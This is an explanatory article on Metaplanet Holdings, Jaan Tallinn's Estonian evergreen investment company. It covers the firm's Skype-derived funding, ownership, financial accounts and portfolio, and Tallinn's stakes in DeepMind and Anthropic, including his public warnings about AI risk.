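# Metaplanet Holdings: Jaan Tallinn's Estonian investment company

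## How money from Skype became an investment company

Metaplanet is a private investment company in Tallinn, Estonia. It belongs almost entirely to Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet telephone service Skype and later became a major funder of work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The company's legal name is Metaplanet Holdings OÜ. OÜ stands for *osaühing*, an Estonian private limited company, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Metaplanet Inc. of Tokyo is an unrelated business. Fortune's *Metaplanet* describes it as a music distributor from 1999 that moved into hotels and then, in 2024, into buying bitcoin.

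A holding company exists mainly to own shares and other assets, so it can be worth a great deal with almost no sales revenue. On its LinkedIn page, Metaplanet also calls itself an "evergreen" firm. An ordinary venture capital fund collects money from outside investors and has to pay them back after a set period, usually about ten years, so it must sell its holdings by then. An evergreen firm has no end date, so it can keep its stakes for as long as it likes and reinvest what it earns. Tallinn's money came first from Skype, though published accounts disagree about when, and later from cryptocurrency and from the investments themselves.

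### The engineers' stake in Skype

Tallinn, born in 1972, began by writing computer games with two school friends, Ahti Heinla and Priit Kasesalu, at a small company called Bluemoon. Their game Kosmonaut was the first commercial computer game written in Estonia, according to the team page of Ambient Sound Investments, a company the friends later set up. They then worked on the file-sharing program Kazaa and later on Skype, both for the Swede Niklas Zennström and the Dane Janus Friis. Estonia.ee's *The final call* credits Zennström and Friis with the business idea behind Skype and the three Estonians with the software. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a biography from the Singapore Conference on AI, calls Tallinn a "founding engineer" of Skype, which is more exact than "co-founder", the term press reports often use. It also lists the two institutes he later co-founded, the Centre for the Study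 of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

A fourth engineer, Toivo Annus, ran Skype's engineering organisation in Tallinn and did much of its hiring. In 2003 the four men formed Ambient Sound Investments (ASI). By its own account, ASI began as an equal partnership formed to hold a minority stake in Skype.

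The American auction site eBay announced in mid-September 2005 that it would buy Skype. Kurm (2005), in *Skype shakes up the way*, put the price at about $2.6 billion and expected the four engineers to top the list of Estonian millionaires once the sale went through. Half the price was in cash and half in eBay stock, according to IEEE Spectrum, and eBay later paid Zennström and Friis another $530 million. ASI says it sold its Skype shares at the end of 2005.

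How much the engineers received is less clear. The Baltic Times' *The many offspring of Skype* (2011) converts the price to a little over €2 billion and reports that roughly €100 million of it, a little under 5%, stayed in Estonia, most of it in ASI. If the whole €100 million had gone to ASI, an equal split would have given Tallinn about €25 million. This estimate relies on a newspaper's round number. The true figure could be lower, because some of the €100 million went elsewhere in Estonia, or higher, because the four men also had millions of euros in personal funds, according to the same article. ASI's later finances are consistent with this order of magnitude. In its first four years as an investor it put more than €17.3 million into over 30 companies, and at the start of 2010 it still had more than €50 million in liquid assets. Its website now lists over €100 million under management,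 which includes any investment gains since then.

Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* attributes Tallinn's fortune to selling Skype in 2009, but that date is almost certainly a mistake. ASI reports that it sold its shares in 2005, and Estonia.ee also has Tallinn selling that year. The seller in 2009 was eBay. The Associated Press story *EBay completes sale of Skype for $2 billion* (2009) reports that a group of investors paid about $1.9 billion, with $125 million to follow, for 70% of the company, and eBay kept the rest. Zennström and Friis became part-owners again, with 14%, after settling a legal dispute over software that Skype depended on. Selling in 2005 also meant that the engineers' stake gained nothing from the largest rise in Skype's price, which came when Microsoft agreed to pay $8.5 billion for the company, as Fortune (2011) reported.

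### Investing together

With its Skype shares gone, ASI became an investment firm. The fullest description of how it worked is *A Technology-focused Angel Investor* (Kirihata, 2016), a case study by a business scholar who interviewed Tallinn in March 2015. It dates ASI's first investment to March 2006, when ASI put $2 million into Clifton, an Estonian semiconductor maker. Two months later ASI paid €500,000 for a third of Modesat, a radio technology company with ten employees. ASI's exit from Modesat came in 2012, when the American chip company Xilinx bought it. An exit is an event that lets investors turn a stake into money, usually a sale of the company or a stock market listing. ASI's first exit was in September 2008, when the family website MyHeritage bought its rival Kindo seven months after ASI had invested in it.

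ASI used only its founders' money, so it had no outside investors to repay and no deadline to sell. The same is true of Metaplanet, but the two differ in who makes the investment decisions. A proposal to ASI went through five stages, from a first look to a signed agreement with the other shareholders. Tallinn told Kirihata that decisions basically required the approval of all the members, about ten people, including the four founders. ASI typically invested between half a million and two million euros and took about a quarter of a company's shares.

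This arrangement spreads the risk and the work among the partners. Heinla could check the technology, Annus knew how to build an engineering team, and a bad investment cost each of them only part of the loss. But an idea that persuades only one partner doesn't get funded, and each partner gets only a share of any gain. An investor with his own company can back whatever he likes, whenever he likes, and keeps the whole gain or bears the whole loss.

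This freedom probably mattered more to Tallinn as his interests changed. Semafor traces his concern about AI to a four-hour conversation in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was among the first to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. At the time, ASI's investments were in websites, consumer software and telecommunications. Metaplanet says it invests in deep technology, meaning products that depend on new science or engineering, and particularly in technology that helps humanity survive in the long term. It is unknown whether Tallinn's partners would have turned down such investments. SCAI's biography of him still listed him as a partner at ASI in December 2023. It also listed him as an angel investor, someone who puts his own money into young companies, and gave Metaplanet's web address for that role.

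### Registered in 2006, "founded" in 2011

Metaplanet Holdings OÜ was established on 18 January 2006, according to Regia's *Metaplanet Holdings OÜ*, a page of Estonian company-register data that shows Tallinn on the board from that day. This was just after ASI sold its Skype shares and about two months before ASI made its first investment. However, Metaplanet gives its founding year as 2011 on LinkedIn.

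The two dates do not have to conflict, since the first is when the company was legally created and the second may be when it started doing business. Evidence about the five years between them is thin. Regia's balance-sheet totals start only with 2019, and the first value added tax registration it lists dates from March 2015. Its current shareholder entries date from autumn 2024, so they do not prove who owned the company in 2006, although Tallinn is the obvious candidate because he has been on the board throughout. He most likely set the company up to hold his personal share of the Skype money, or other private assets, while he invested in start-ups through ASI. This is an inference, but the timing and the report in The Baltic Times of the founders' personal funds support it.

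More clues point to 2011, and the best is Kirihata's list of ASI's deals. It covers 28 companies that ASI backed or helped to set up, starting in March 2006. ASI made eleven of the deals in 2008, five in 2009 and the last, with the Singapore company Progeniq, in April 2010. From then until the list ends in August 2013, it shows six exits and no new deals. According to ASI's team page, Annus was active as an individual investor from 2011, the year Metaplanet gives for its own founding. Of the nine Estonian companies in which Regia lists a Metaplanet stake, the oldest, Qminder, dates from November 2011.

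Together these clues suggest that around 2011 the engineers moved from investing mostly as a group to investing mostly on their own, and that Metaplanet counts its age from when Tallinn began using it for that purpose. None of the clues is strong by itself. Kirihata compiled the list from ASI's website and interviews, so it may have gaps, and in 2015 Tallinn still described ASI's way of choosing companies in the present tense. Regia's list covers only the stakes in Estonian companies that Metaplanet has kept, so it would omit any earlier investment that Metaplanet has since sold. The company may also simply have taken its present name in 2011. The register date gives the age of the legal entity, while the 2011 date rests on the firm's word and is best read as when Metaplanet started investing.

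### The second fortune

Tallinn later became much richer than his likely share of the Skype money can explain. By 2019 one business publication had put his wealth at $900 million, roughly thirty times the €25 million he might have received from an equal split. Both figures are uncertain, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference, part of which came from cryptocurrency.

Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported Tallinn's statement that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. Tallinn was explaining why he had given cryptocurrency to Faculty, a London AI company, to pay for research on making AI systems safer. He gave 350 units of ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, worth about $316,000. He said that turning the cryptocurrency into cash first would have meant paying capital gains tax and so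 giving less. The gifts are better documented than his remark about his wealth, since Faculty recorded them in its filings with the British companies register.

The tax explanation implies that the coins had risen in value since he acquired them, but it does not show when he bought them or how many he had. Tallinn was talking about his personal wealth, and coins he holds in his own name are not assets of his company, so the statement does not show that Metaplanet owned any cryptocurrency. The same article separately names Metaplanet Holdings as his investment company and reports, from Faculty's filings, that it held just under 9% of Faculty's shares. Tallinn had made his original investment in Faculty in ordinary money. He may have sold coins at other times to pay for Metaplanet's investments, but Kahn's account does not show that he did.

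The statement is also out of date, because it was made in November 2020, before Tallinn led the AI company Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, in which investors bought $124 million of newly issued shares. In September 2026 one of the compilers of the Estonian rich list published by the business newspaper Äripäev said that Anthropic made up most of Tallinn's assets, which the list put at €10.3 billion. Two months later Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, had raised the estimate to €15.5 billion before the shares began trading, according to *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026), an article in Äripäev's Russian-language sister paper, Деловые ведомости. Both figures are journalists' estimates of everything Tallinn owns, inside and outside Metaplanet, so they cannot substitute for the company's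 accounts.

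## Who owns and runs Metaplanet, and what its accounts show

Regia lists Metaplanet's total assets at €508.8 million at the end of 2023. That is about a twentieth of Tallinn's total fortune in September 2026, which Äripäev's rich list estimated at €10.3 billion. The two figures are nearly three years apart, and a company's accounts can value a stake at far less than a buyer would pay for it.

Regia and Krediidiraportid, the Estonian credit-report service of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, both copy their data from the Estonian business register. Krediidiraportid's page, *Metaplanet Holdings OÜ*, also lists yearly profits and losses. The totals on both sites are reliable because they come from the company's annual reports, but the sites leave out the notes that explain them, so the reasons behind the totals are partly inferred.

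### Shareholders and control

Metaplanet is registered in Tallinn under the code 11210545 and has a share capital of €1,000,079. This is the face value of its shares, which can be much smaller than the value of what a company owns. Jaan Tallinn holds €1,000,000 of it, or 99.992%. Rauno Miljand, who runs the firm with him, holds €46, and the company itself holds the other €33.

In an Estonian private limited company, votes are proportional to the face value of shares unless the articles of association (the company's internal rules) provide otherwise, and a company cannot vote with its own shares. Metaplanet's voting shares have a total face value of 1,000,046 euros, and Tallinn holds 99.995% of them. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority and changes to the articles need two thirds, so Tallinn can appoint and dismiss the board, decide what happens to profits or wind the company up without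 anyone else's agreement. Miljand's holding is below the tenth of share capital normally needed to demand a shareholders' meeting.

Regia also lists Tallinn as the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately controls it, from 26 September 2018. Estonia began requiring companies to report their beneficial owners that month, so the date probably reflects the new rule rather than a purchase. The entry still shows that Tallinn controlled Metaplanet six years before the current shareholder entries, which date from September and October 2024.

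Metaplanet's share structure changed in autumn 2024. The register recorded amendments on 26 September and 3 October, Miljand's holding dates from 4 October, and the company's €33 holding in itself dates from 14 October. The two holdings total €79, exactly the amount by which the share capital exceeds €1 million, which suggests that Metaplanet created them in addition to Tallinn's shares. A company does not normally issue new shares to itself, so someone else probably held the €33 before Metaplanet did. Regia lists only current shareholders, so it does not identify the earlier holder.

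If Miljand's €46 stake is an ordinary share, it is too small to be a serious reward, since it corresponds to about €23,000 of the company's 2023 assets before subtracting any debts. It may just make him a partner formally. Or the articles of association may give his shares special rights, such as a larger part of future profits, which is a common way for investment firms to pay the people who choose the investments. The articles, which Estonian companies have to file with the register, would show whether his shares have such rights.

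### Who can act for the company

Tallinn has been on the management board since 2006 and Miljand since 25 November 2022. According to Krediidiraportid, which quotes the register, every board member may represent the company in all transactions. Either man can therefore sign a contract or buy or sell a stake without the other's signature. This rule governs dealings with outsiders, and within the company Tallinn can still limit what Miljand does or remove him from the board.

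Keiu Heinpalu has been the company's procurator (*prokurist* in Estonian) since 11 February 2021. A procurator holds a standing power of attorney that appears in the public register, so banks and business partners can rely on it without asking for a separate document. She may carry out any legal act connected with the company's business, but she may sell or mortgage its real estate only if the register entry expressly grants that right. The post does not make her a board member, and the board remains responsible for managing the company.

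MergerLinks' *Metaplanet Holdings*, a page in a commercial database of company deals, lists Miljand as managing partner. That title is common in venture capital and has no legal meaning in an Estonian company, but it fits his board seat and small shareholding. MergerLinks also lists Oliver Worsley as chief executive, but this is much less certain. The register lists him neither as a board member nor as procurator, so even if he was chief executive, the title alone would not have allowed him to sign for the company. Other investor databases connect Alexey Morgunov with the firm, but he is not in the current register entries or among the senior managers on MergerLinks. Neither man's role should be treated as established without a statement from Metaplanet or the man himself.

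Metaplanet had one employee in 2021, two in both 2022 and 2023, and three in 2024, though these counts may leave out board members and outside advisers. Altss' *Metaplanet Holdings*, a page in an investor database, counts more than 170 companies on the firm's portfolio page. Three people cannot take an active part in running that many businesses, so Metaplanet is presumably a minority shareholder in most of them and leaves the work to the founders and larger investors.

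### What the accounts show

The asset figures below come from Regia, and the results and sales from Krediidiraportid. Current assets are cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash within a year. Long-term assets are everything else, which for a holding company is mostly shares in other companies.

| Year | Current assets (€m) | Long-term assets (€m) | Total assets (€m) | Net result (€m) | Sales (€) |
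|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 27.3 | 68.9 | 96.3 | – | – |
| 2020 | 33.0 | 117.7 | 150.7 | – | – |
| 2021 | 145.3 | 324.2 | 469.5 | +99.8 | 4,290 |
| 2022 | 31.0 | 440.4 | 471.4 | −97.1 | 18,000 |
| 2023 | 65.3 | 443.5 | 508.8 | −19.4 | 18,000 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | −72.2 | 0 |

A dash means that neither site gives a figure for that year. Metaplanet usually files its annual report just before the end-of-June deadline, and Regia's copy of the register dates from 12 June 2025, before the report for 2024 was filed. Neither site gives annual accounts for 2025.

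Regia classes Metaplanet's small sales as income from renting out property, which is unrelated to its investing. Regia also shows that the company owns no real estate, so it was most likely subletting part of an office.

A company with sales of €18,000 and two employees can lose €97 million in a year because its result depends on its investments. When a holding company sells a stake, the gain or loss goes into its result, but the sale price does not count as sales revenue. Neither do dividends or interest. The result can also change without a sale, depending on how the company values its holdings.

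Suppose a company buys a stake for €1 million, and a year later new investors pay a price that values the stake at €10 million. If the company records its stakes at fair value, an estimate of the current market price, it reports a €9 million profit without receiving any cash. If the stake's value then falls to €4 million, it reports a €6 million loss. A company that records its stakes at cost would keep this one at €1 million and report a profit only when it sold the stake. It would report a loss only if the stake became worth less than €1 million. Estonian accounting rules generally call for fair value where a company can measure it reliably and allow cost where it cannot, as often happens with young companies whose shares do not trade.

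Metaplanet's 2021 profit and 2022 loss almost cancel out. Fair-value accounting would likely produce this pattern, since technology share prices soared in 2021 and fell sharply in 2022. But profitable sales in 2021 and write-downs in 2022 could also produce it, and the company may well use fair value for some holdings and cost for others.

The 2024 loss is harder to explain, because technology shares rose strongly that year. Metaplanet may have written down its stakes in particular start-ups. If it had held a large stake in Anthropic at fair value, rising prices would have pushed the result towards a profit, so the loss is relevant to who owns Tallinn's shares in that company.

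### Money from outside the business

In 2021 Metaplanet's total assets rose by €318.8 million, more than three times that year's profit. The €219.0 million not explained by profit must have come from borrowing, from money or property the owners put in, or from increases in asset values that were not counted as profit. Some accounting rules allow a company to add such increases directly to its equity (what is left after subtracting debts).

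The following years show the same gap. Metaplanet lost €97.1 million in 2022, but its assets grew by €1.9 million, so about €99.0 million came from something other than its recorded results. In 2023 that amount was €56.8 million. Over the three years the company lost €16.7 million in total while its assets grew by €358.1 million, so roughly €375 million came from other sources.

Tallinn is the most likely source of the funding. Any outsider who had put in hundreds of millions of euros in return for shares would probably still be listed as a shareholder, and none is. Banks seldom lend that much against stakes in young, unlisted companies. Tallinn had the means, and he could have provided cash or transferred shares and other assets he already owned, either as a loan or as a permanent contribution. A share capital of only about €1 million is consistent with this, because a company can record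 nearly all of an owner's contribution as reserves.

If this is right, Metaplanet's assets grew between 2020 and 2023 mainly because Tallinn moved wealth into the company, so the growth is weak evidence of how well the investments did. The losses are also weak evidence, because stakes valued at cost may have gained a great deal without any effect on the accounts. The cash-flow statement and the list of debts in the 2021 annual report would show where the money came from.

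Metaplanet's current assets rose by €112.3 million in 2021 and fell by €114.3 million in 2022, while its long-term assets rose by €116.2 million in 2022. The simplest explanation is that Metaplanet received or earned a large amount of cash in 2021 and spent it on long-term stakes in 2022. Current assets could also have fallen because a short-term holding lost value. Cryptocurrency would fit, since its price collapsed in 2022, but the totals do not show whether Metaplanet ever held any.

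Less money seems to have flowed in the other direction, at least in 2024. Estonia does not tax profits that stay in a company. It taxes them when the company pays them out as dividends, and it taxes many gifts and share buy-backs in a similar way. This suits an evergreen firm that reinvests its gains.

Metaplanet paid €864,035 in state taxes in 2024, including €602,367 in the last quarter. Payroll taxes and value added tax explain only a small part of the last quarter's bill, and the remaining €555,000 or so would match a taxable payout of about €2.2 million at the ordinary rate. This payout was probably a dividend or a gift. The company also acquired €33 of its own shares that quarter, but they would have been worth less than €20,000 unless they carried special rights. Taxable gifts are therefore unlikely to have caused more than a small part of the €72.2 million loss. Metaplanet could still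 have made larger transfers to Tallinn by repaying a loan from him, since the repayment would not have been taxable.

### Metaware Capital

Tallinn and Miljand also make up the board of a newer company at the same address. Krediidiraportid's *Metaware Capital OÜ* gives a registration date of 26 March 2025 and share capital of €10,000. It had one employee in 2025 and made a net profit of €2,029,619 with no sales revenue. That profit would be very hard to earn on €10,000 in about nine months, so the company must also have received loans or other assets, or made its gain on a single unusually good deal.

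The two companies share an address and a board, so they are under common management, but this does not show who owns Metaware Capital. It is probably not a subsidiary of Metaplanet. Regia's list of Metaplanet's stakes in Estonian companies, as it stood on 12 June 2025, includes a holding from 17 March that year but not Metaware Capital, which was then eleven weeks old. It would fit these facts better if Tallinn owned Metaware Capital directly, perhaps with Miljand. If so, Metaplanet's accounts would not include Metaware Capital's profits and assets, and would not cover even all the investments that the two men manage together.

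### The American adviser entry

Altss labels Metaplanet a "Private Fund Adviser" and, in the United States, an "Exempt Reporting Adviser" with the number CRD 339143. CRD stands for Central Registration Depository, a numbering system for American brokers and investment advisers.

Firms that manage other people's investments for pay normally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. One exemption covers advisers whose only clients are venture capital funds. Another covers advisers to private funds if they manage less than $150 million from offices in the United States, however much they manage abroad. A firm that uses either exemption must still file part of the SEC's standard form, Form ADV, and update it every year. It must report who owns and controls it, which funds it advises, how large they are and whether it has a disciplinary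 record. The SEC may inspect the firm, and the rules against fraud apply to it, but it is exempt from most of a registered adviser's duties. Using an exemption does not mean that the SEC has licensed or approved the firm.

This status would be odd for Metaplanet, because a company that invests only its owner's money has no clients and so normally has nothing to report. If the entry is Metaplanet's, the firm or a company connected with it probably manages a fund that includes other people's money, which would add significantly to what the Estonian register shows. Altss is the only source for the entry, and it mentions no such fund.

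The entry could also belong to a different business with a similar name. FilingReader's *Metaplanet establishes $5bn US holding company for Bitcoin operations* (2025) reports that Metaplanet Inc., the Tokyo company, announced a Miami subsidiary called Metaplanet Holdings Inc. in July 2025. That subsidiary exists to oversee its parent's bitcoin business and has no obvious reason to file as a fund adviser either, so the mismatch does not help identify which company filed. Form ADV is public and gives the filer's full legal name and address, so the filing under CRD 339143 would identify the company.

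## What Metaplanet invests in, and its part in Tallinn's AI stakes

On its LinkedIn page, Metaplanet says it makes early-stage investments in "positive deep technologies that support humanity's long-term survival". It says most of its money has gone to science-heavy projects, and that it also funds non-commercial research that could reduce existential risks from AI and other technologies. Motherbase, a business directory, carries the same text, so it doesn't independently confirm these claims. Metaplanet doesn't name the recipients of its research funding. The best-documented gifts for such research are the ether and bitcoin that Faculty received for safety research, which Kahn attributes to Tallinn himself.

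Metaplanet has no deadline to sell, which suits its stated aim because products based on new science can take more than ten years to reach a market. The firm says it keeps financing companies as they grow. It also says it has a single limited partner, meaning an investor who supplies money without managing it. That partner is presumably Tallinn, which makes it less likely that the firm manages other people's money, although the American adviser entry seemed to imply that it does.

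An evergreen firm may still have to give up a stake it would rather have kept, because a small shareholder usually can't stop the sale of a whole company.

### How many companies

In November 2020 Tallinn told CNBC that he had put around £100 million of his own money into start-ups. The article, republished by NBC Chicago, gives the number of companies as between 100 and 200, with about 100 still operating. That is an average of £500,000 to £1 million per company. He was adding roughly one company a month, with investments of $500,000 to several million dollars. He invested through several firms, mainly Metaplanet, so his totals include some investments that were not Metaplanet's.

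Metaplanet says that, as of 2023, it had invested in more than 150 start-ups and made more than 50 "successful exits". The first number fits what Tallinn told CNBC, since one company a month would have added another 25 to 35 by then. The second is harder to judge because the firm doesn't define success, so it might include selling a few shares to another investor at a small profit.

Investor databases mostly list lower totals. The undated figures on Vestbee, Pipeseed, Unicorn Nest and Superscout range from seven companies to over 130 investments.

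| Who counted | Companies or investments | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, all his firms (2020) | 100 to 200 companies | – |
| Metaplanet (2023) | more than 150 companies | more than 50 |
| Vestbee | more than 130 investments | – |
| Pipeseed | more than 94 companies | 3 |
| Unicorn Nest | 85 investments in 62 companies | – |
| Superscout | 7 companies | – |

The database totals are best read as minimums, because databases depend heavily on announced funding rounds and a $500,000 investment in a very young company often goes unannounced. They also credit some deals to Tallinn personally. StartupIntros, another database, lists him but not Metaplanet among the investors in Fabric Systems in 2022 and Luminate in 2024, but lists both for the wind-turbine company Aerones. Metaplanet may also count deals that Tallinn first made in his own name. Exits are even harder to track, because the buyer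 of a small start-up seldom publishes the names of everyone who sold.

StartupIntros lists Metaplanet in eleven rounds between April and December 2022, which is close to Tallinn's one a month, but in only five in 2023, three in 2024 and four from January to early July 2025. The firm may have slowed down, or its deals may have attracted less publicity. Some of these rounds were repeat investments in companies it already partly owned.

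### Stakes on record

Metaplanet's investments are best documented for Estonian companies, whose shareholders appear in the business register. In June 2025 Regia listed nine holdings, all minority stakes and most of them small. The largest was 43.55% of Fleep, which makes a messaging service, followed by 15% of Respiray, a maker of wearable air purifiers, and 9.86% of Jobbatical, which helps employers relocate foreign staff. The other six ranged from 2.12% to 7.71%.

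Few of these companies have an obvious connection with humanity's survival. Qminder, for example, sells software for managing queues. The firm's stated aim is therefore a poor guide to any particular investment, especially an early Estonian one. The firm's description of itself could still be accurate, because it is about where most of the money went, and the register lists percentages rather than the sums invested.

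Outside Estonia the best evidence comes from founders who have named Metaplanet as an investor in LinkedIn posts that the firm shared:

- H3X, an American maker of electric motors, raised $20 million in its Series A. Its chief executive listed Metaplanet among the existing investors, next to the defence company Lockheed Martin.
- Perceptive Space, which forecasts the effects of solar activity on satellites, raised $2.8 million. Its founder thanked Rauno Miljand of Metaplanet by name.
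- Zama, a French company that develops ways of computing on encrypted data, raised $73 million, much of it for use with blockchains.

These sums are for whole rounds, and Metaplanet's part in them is not public.

The evidence for investments in energy, robotics and biotechnology is weaker because it comes from the database StartupIntros rather than from the companies. StartupIntros lists Metaplanet in a $33 million round for Modern Hydrogen in March 2023, alongside Bill Gates, and in rounds of $32 million and $62 million for Aerones, whose robots inspect and repair wind turbines. It also lists investments in the biotechnology company Parallel Bio, which raised $21 million in June 2025, and the health-testing company SiPhox Health. All of these are plausible given what Metaplanet says it looks for, but StartupIntros lists the firm twice as an investor in one round for a company called Helios,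 so its data contains at least some errors.

The stake in Faculty is better documented. It was just under 9% in 2020, though any sale or new issue of shares since then would have changed that figure. Tallinn's gift to the company was for research on present-day AI. He told Kahn that methods for making today's systems easier to understand could also make systems smarter than people safer to use. Faculty used the gift to hire several safety specialists.

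Faculty also shows what a hands-off investor can miss. Vestbee says Metaplanet has a "no-meddling policy" towards the companies it backs. Under an earlier name, Faculty had worked for Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, and Tallinn told CNBC that he hadn't known. An investor who wants to make AI companies more careful presumably has to watch them more closely.

### DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

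Tallinn's best-known investments are in laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems. The first was DeepMind, which was founded in London in 2010 and which Google bought for $600 million in 2014. An encyclopedia biography of Tallinn says he invested in its Series A and sat on its board. He was probably already worried about AI when he invested, because his conversation with Yudkowsky took place in 2009, before DeepMind existed, though Kahn writes that the investment first made him worry.

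The second was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded in 2021. In May that year, Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A with Tallinn as lead investor, the one who normally negotiates the terms. Accounts differ on who approached whom first. Semafor reports that Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the plan. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Amodei was looking for investors and turned to Tallinn among others.

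It is also unclear whether Tallinn ever funded OpenAI. Kahn calls him an early backer. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and met its staff regularly, but in the end put no money in. The two accounts may not conflict, since an early backer need not have given money. If they do, Semafor's is more likely to be right, because it is more detailed and draws on an interview with Tallinn. Kahn mentions OpenAI only in passing, in a comparison with Elon Musk. The World Economic Forum names DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of Tallinn's AI investments, but not OpenAI.

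### Whose name is on the shares

Databases often credit these investments to Metaplanet, as Vestbee does for DeepMind and Superscout does for Anthropic. Neither cites a document, and a database could easily merge a firm's deals with its owner's.

Anthropic named Tallinn in its 2021 announcement, along with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, but did not mention Metaplanet. This is only slight evidence that he bought the shares himself, because rich people often invest through companies while the press release names the person. If Tallinn did use a company, it may not have been Metaplanet. Baltic News' *Paper*, a summary of an earlier edition of Äripäev's rich list, connects three companies with him: Ambient Sound Investments, Metaplanet Holdings and Soft Park Investments.

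Metaplanet's accounts suggest that it does not carry the Anthropic stake at market value. Äripäev's latest estimate of Tallinn's whole fortune is €15.5 billion, or about $17 billion, as reported by Деловые ведомости. Anthropic was then worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so his share of the company would have been about 1.6% even if he had owned nothing else. In March 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, the same percentage would have been worth nearly $1 billion, almost twice everything on Metaplanet's books at the end of 2023. Metaplanet's loss in 2024 also suggests this. Either Metaplanet records the shares at cost, or Tallinn holds most of them somewhere else.

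Anthropic's registration statement, the document it filed with the American regulator before selling shares to the public, may identify the legal owner of Tallinn's stake. The agreements with early investors that companies often attach as exhibits are a more promising source than the ownership table. American rules require the table to name only directors, senior executives and holders of more than 5%, so it could omit a stake of Tallinn's size. For DeepMind, the equivalent source is the shareholder lists that British companies had to file with the companies register at the time.

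### Displacing "money that doesn't care"

Tallinn, who thinks AI could kill everyone, told Semafor that he invested in companies building it because he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Whether an investment does this depends on how many other people want to make it.

Suppose a laboratory wants $100 million and investors offer it $150 million. If it takes $30 million from a worried investor, it turns away $30 million from somebody else. It has the same amount to spend and develops AI no faster, but one of its owners now wants it to be careful. If the other investors offer only $70 million, however, the worried investor's $30 million speeds up the race by paying for computers and researchers the laboratory could not otherwise have afforded.

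Even in a crowded round, one investor's money is unlikely to fully replace another's. The laboratory can respond to high demand by selling more shares or raising the price, and an investor who is turned away can put the money into a competitor. Replacing another investor also makes little difference to the laboratory if the worried investor never uses the position to influence it.

The public record does not show whether Anthropic's Series A was oversubscribed, but several of its investors appear to have cared about AI safety. They included Moskovitz, who has given heavily to AI safety work, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Amodei welcomed the investors as people who supported the company's mission. If Tallinn had not invested, much of his share might have gone to others who cared about safety, or to nobody. In either case, he would have displaced little money from investors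 who were careless about safety. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 400 venture investors by 2026, so a careful investor in a late round could more easily have replaced a careless one. But by then a small stake gave an investor almost no influence. The argument that careful investors displace careless ones therefore applies best to late investments, where it matters least, and Tallinn's important investment was early.

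Tallinn saw the problem at the time. He told Semafor that he was glad to see a laboratory focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor could speed up everyone else. He tried to limit the danger by arguing for a board member who would represent his worries, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than taking a seat himself. Tallinn later became a board observer, according to the encyclopedia biography. Observers can normally attend meetings and speak but cannot vote.

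That is some influence, but other directors can outvote a single director, and an observer has no vote. After the 2026 share sale, Anthropic's seven founders controlled 50.1% of the shareholder votes, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, so together they could outvote all the other shareholders on an ordinary resolution. Tallinn had a seat on DeepMind's board, but Google still acquired the company.

By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for six months, and Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Tallinn complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided acting in public. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

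The remaining argument for the investment is that Anthropic was the most careful of the leading laboratories, so it was better for the money and talent to go to Anthropic than to a rival. Tallinn still believed this in 2023. He pointed to Constitutional AI, a method of training models to follow written principles, and to Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude while it dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic had also supported government oversight. But a company can be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough, and Tallinn said he wasn't sure anyone should be doing this work.

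Others reject the comparison or consider it irrelevant. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), published on the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, reported on a statement against the company. Its signatories included Nobel and Turing Prize winners, Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, and Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of a leading advocate of faster AI development. Such a mixed group is unlikely to share a single reason for objecting. The statement is better evidence that people dispute Anthropic's reputation for safety than that any other laboratory is safer.

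### The listing and the call to stop training

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in New York on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). The shares closed at $97.17 that day and were down to about $85 the next afternoon.

Forbes reportedly valued Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion, or about €16.7 billion. That is more than Äripäev's estimate of his entire fortune, but the two may have used different share prices. Äripäev used the offering price of $83. If Forbes used the first day's closing price, the same shares would have been worth about €14.2 billion at the offering price, which fits within Äripäev's total. Both valuations rely on an estimate of how many shares he owns.

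About two weeks later, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people keep AI under control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to training new models because AI is increasingly helping to build more AI, though existing models could stay in use. He feared that new models might begin to improve themselves without human help, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). He called the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models a step in the right direction.

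The BBC noted that some critics regard such warnings as advertising, and others see the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the largest companies to protect their lead. Tallinn's shares make the second suspicion reasonable, because a halt would let Anthropic keep selling Claude while newcomers could not train competing models. But a halt would probably still cost him a great deal. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University told Cameron that Anthropic's share price is based on expectations of enormous future success, which a company barred from training new models would struggle to achieve. Tallinn had also been saying much the same since 2023, when his stake was worth far less.

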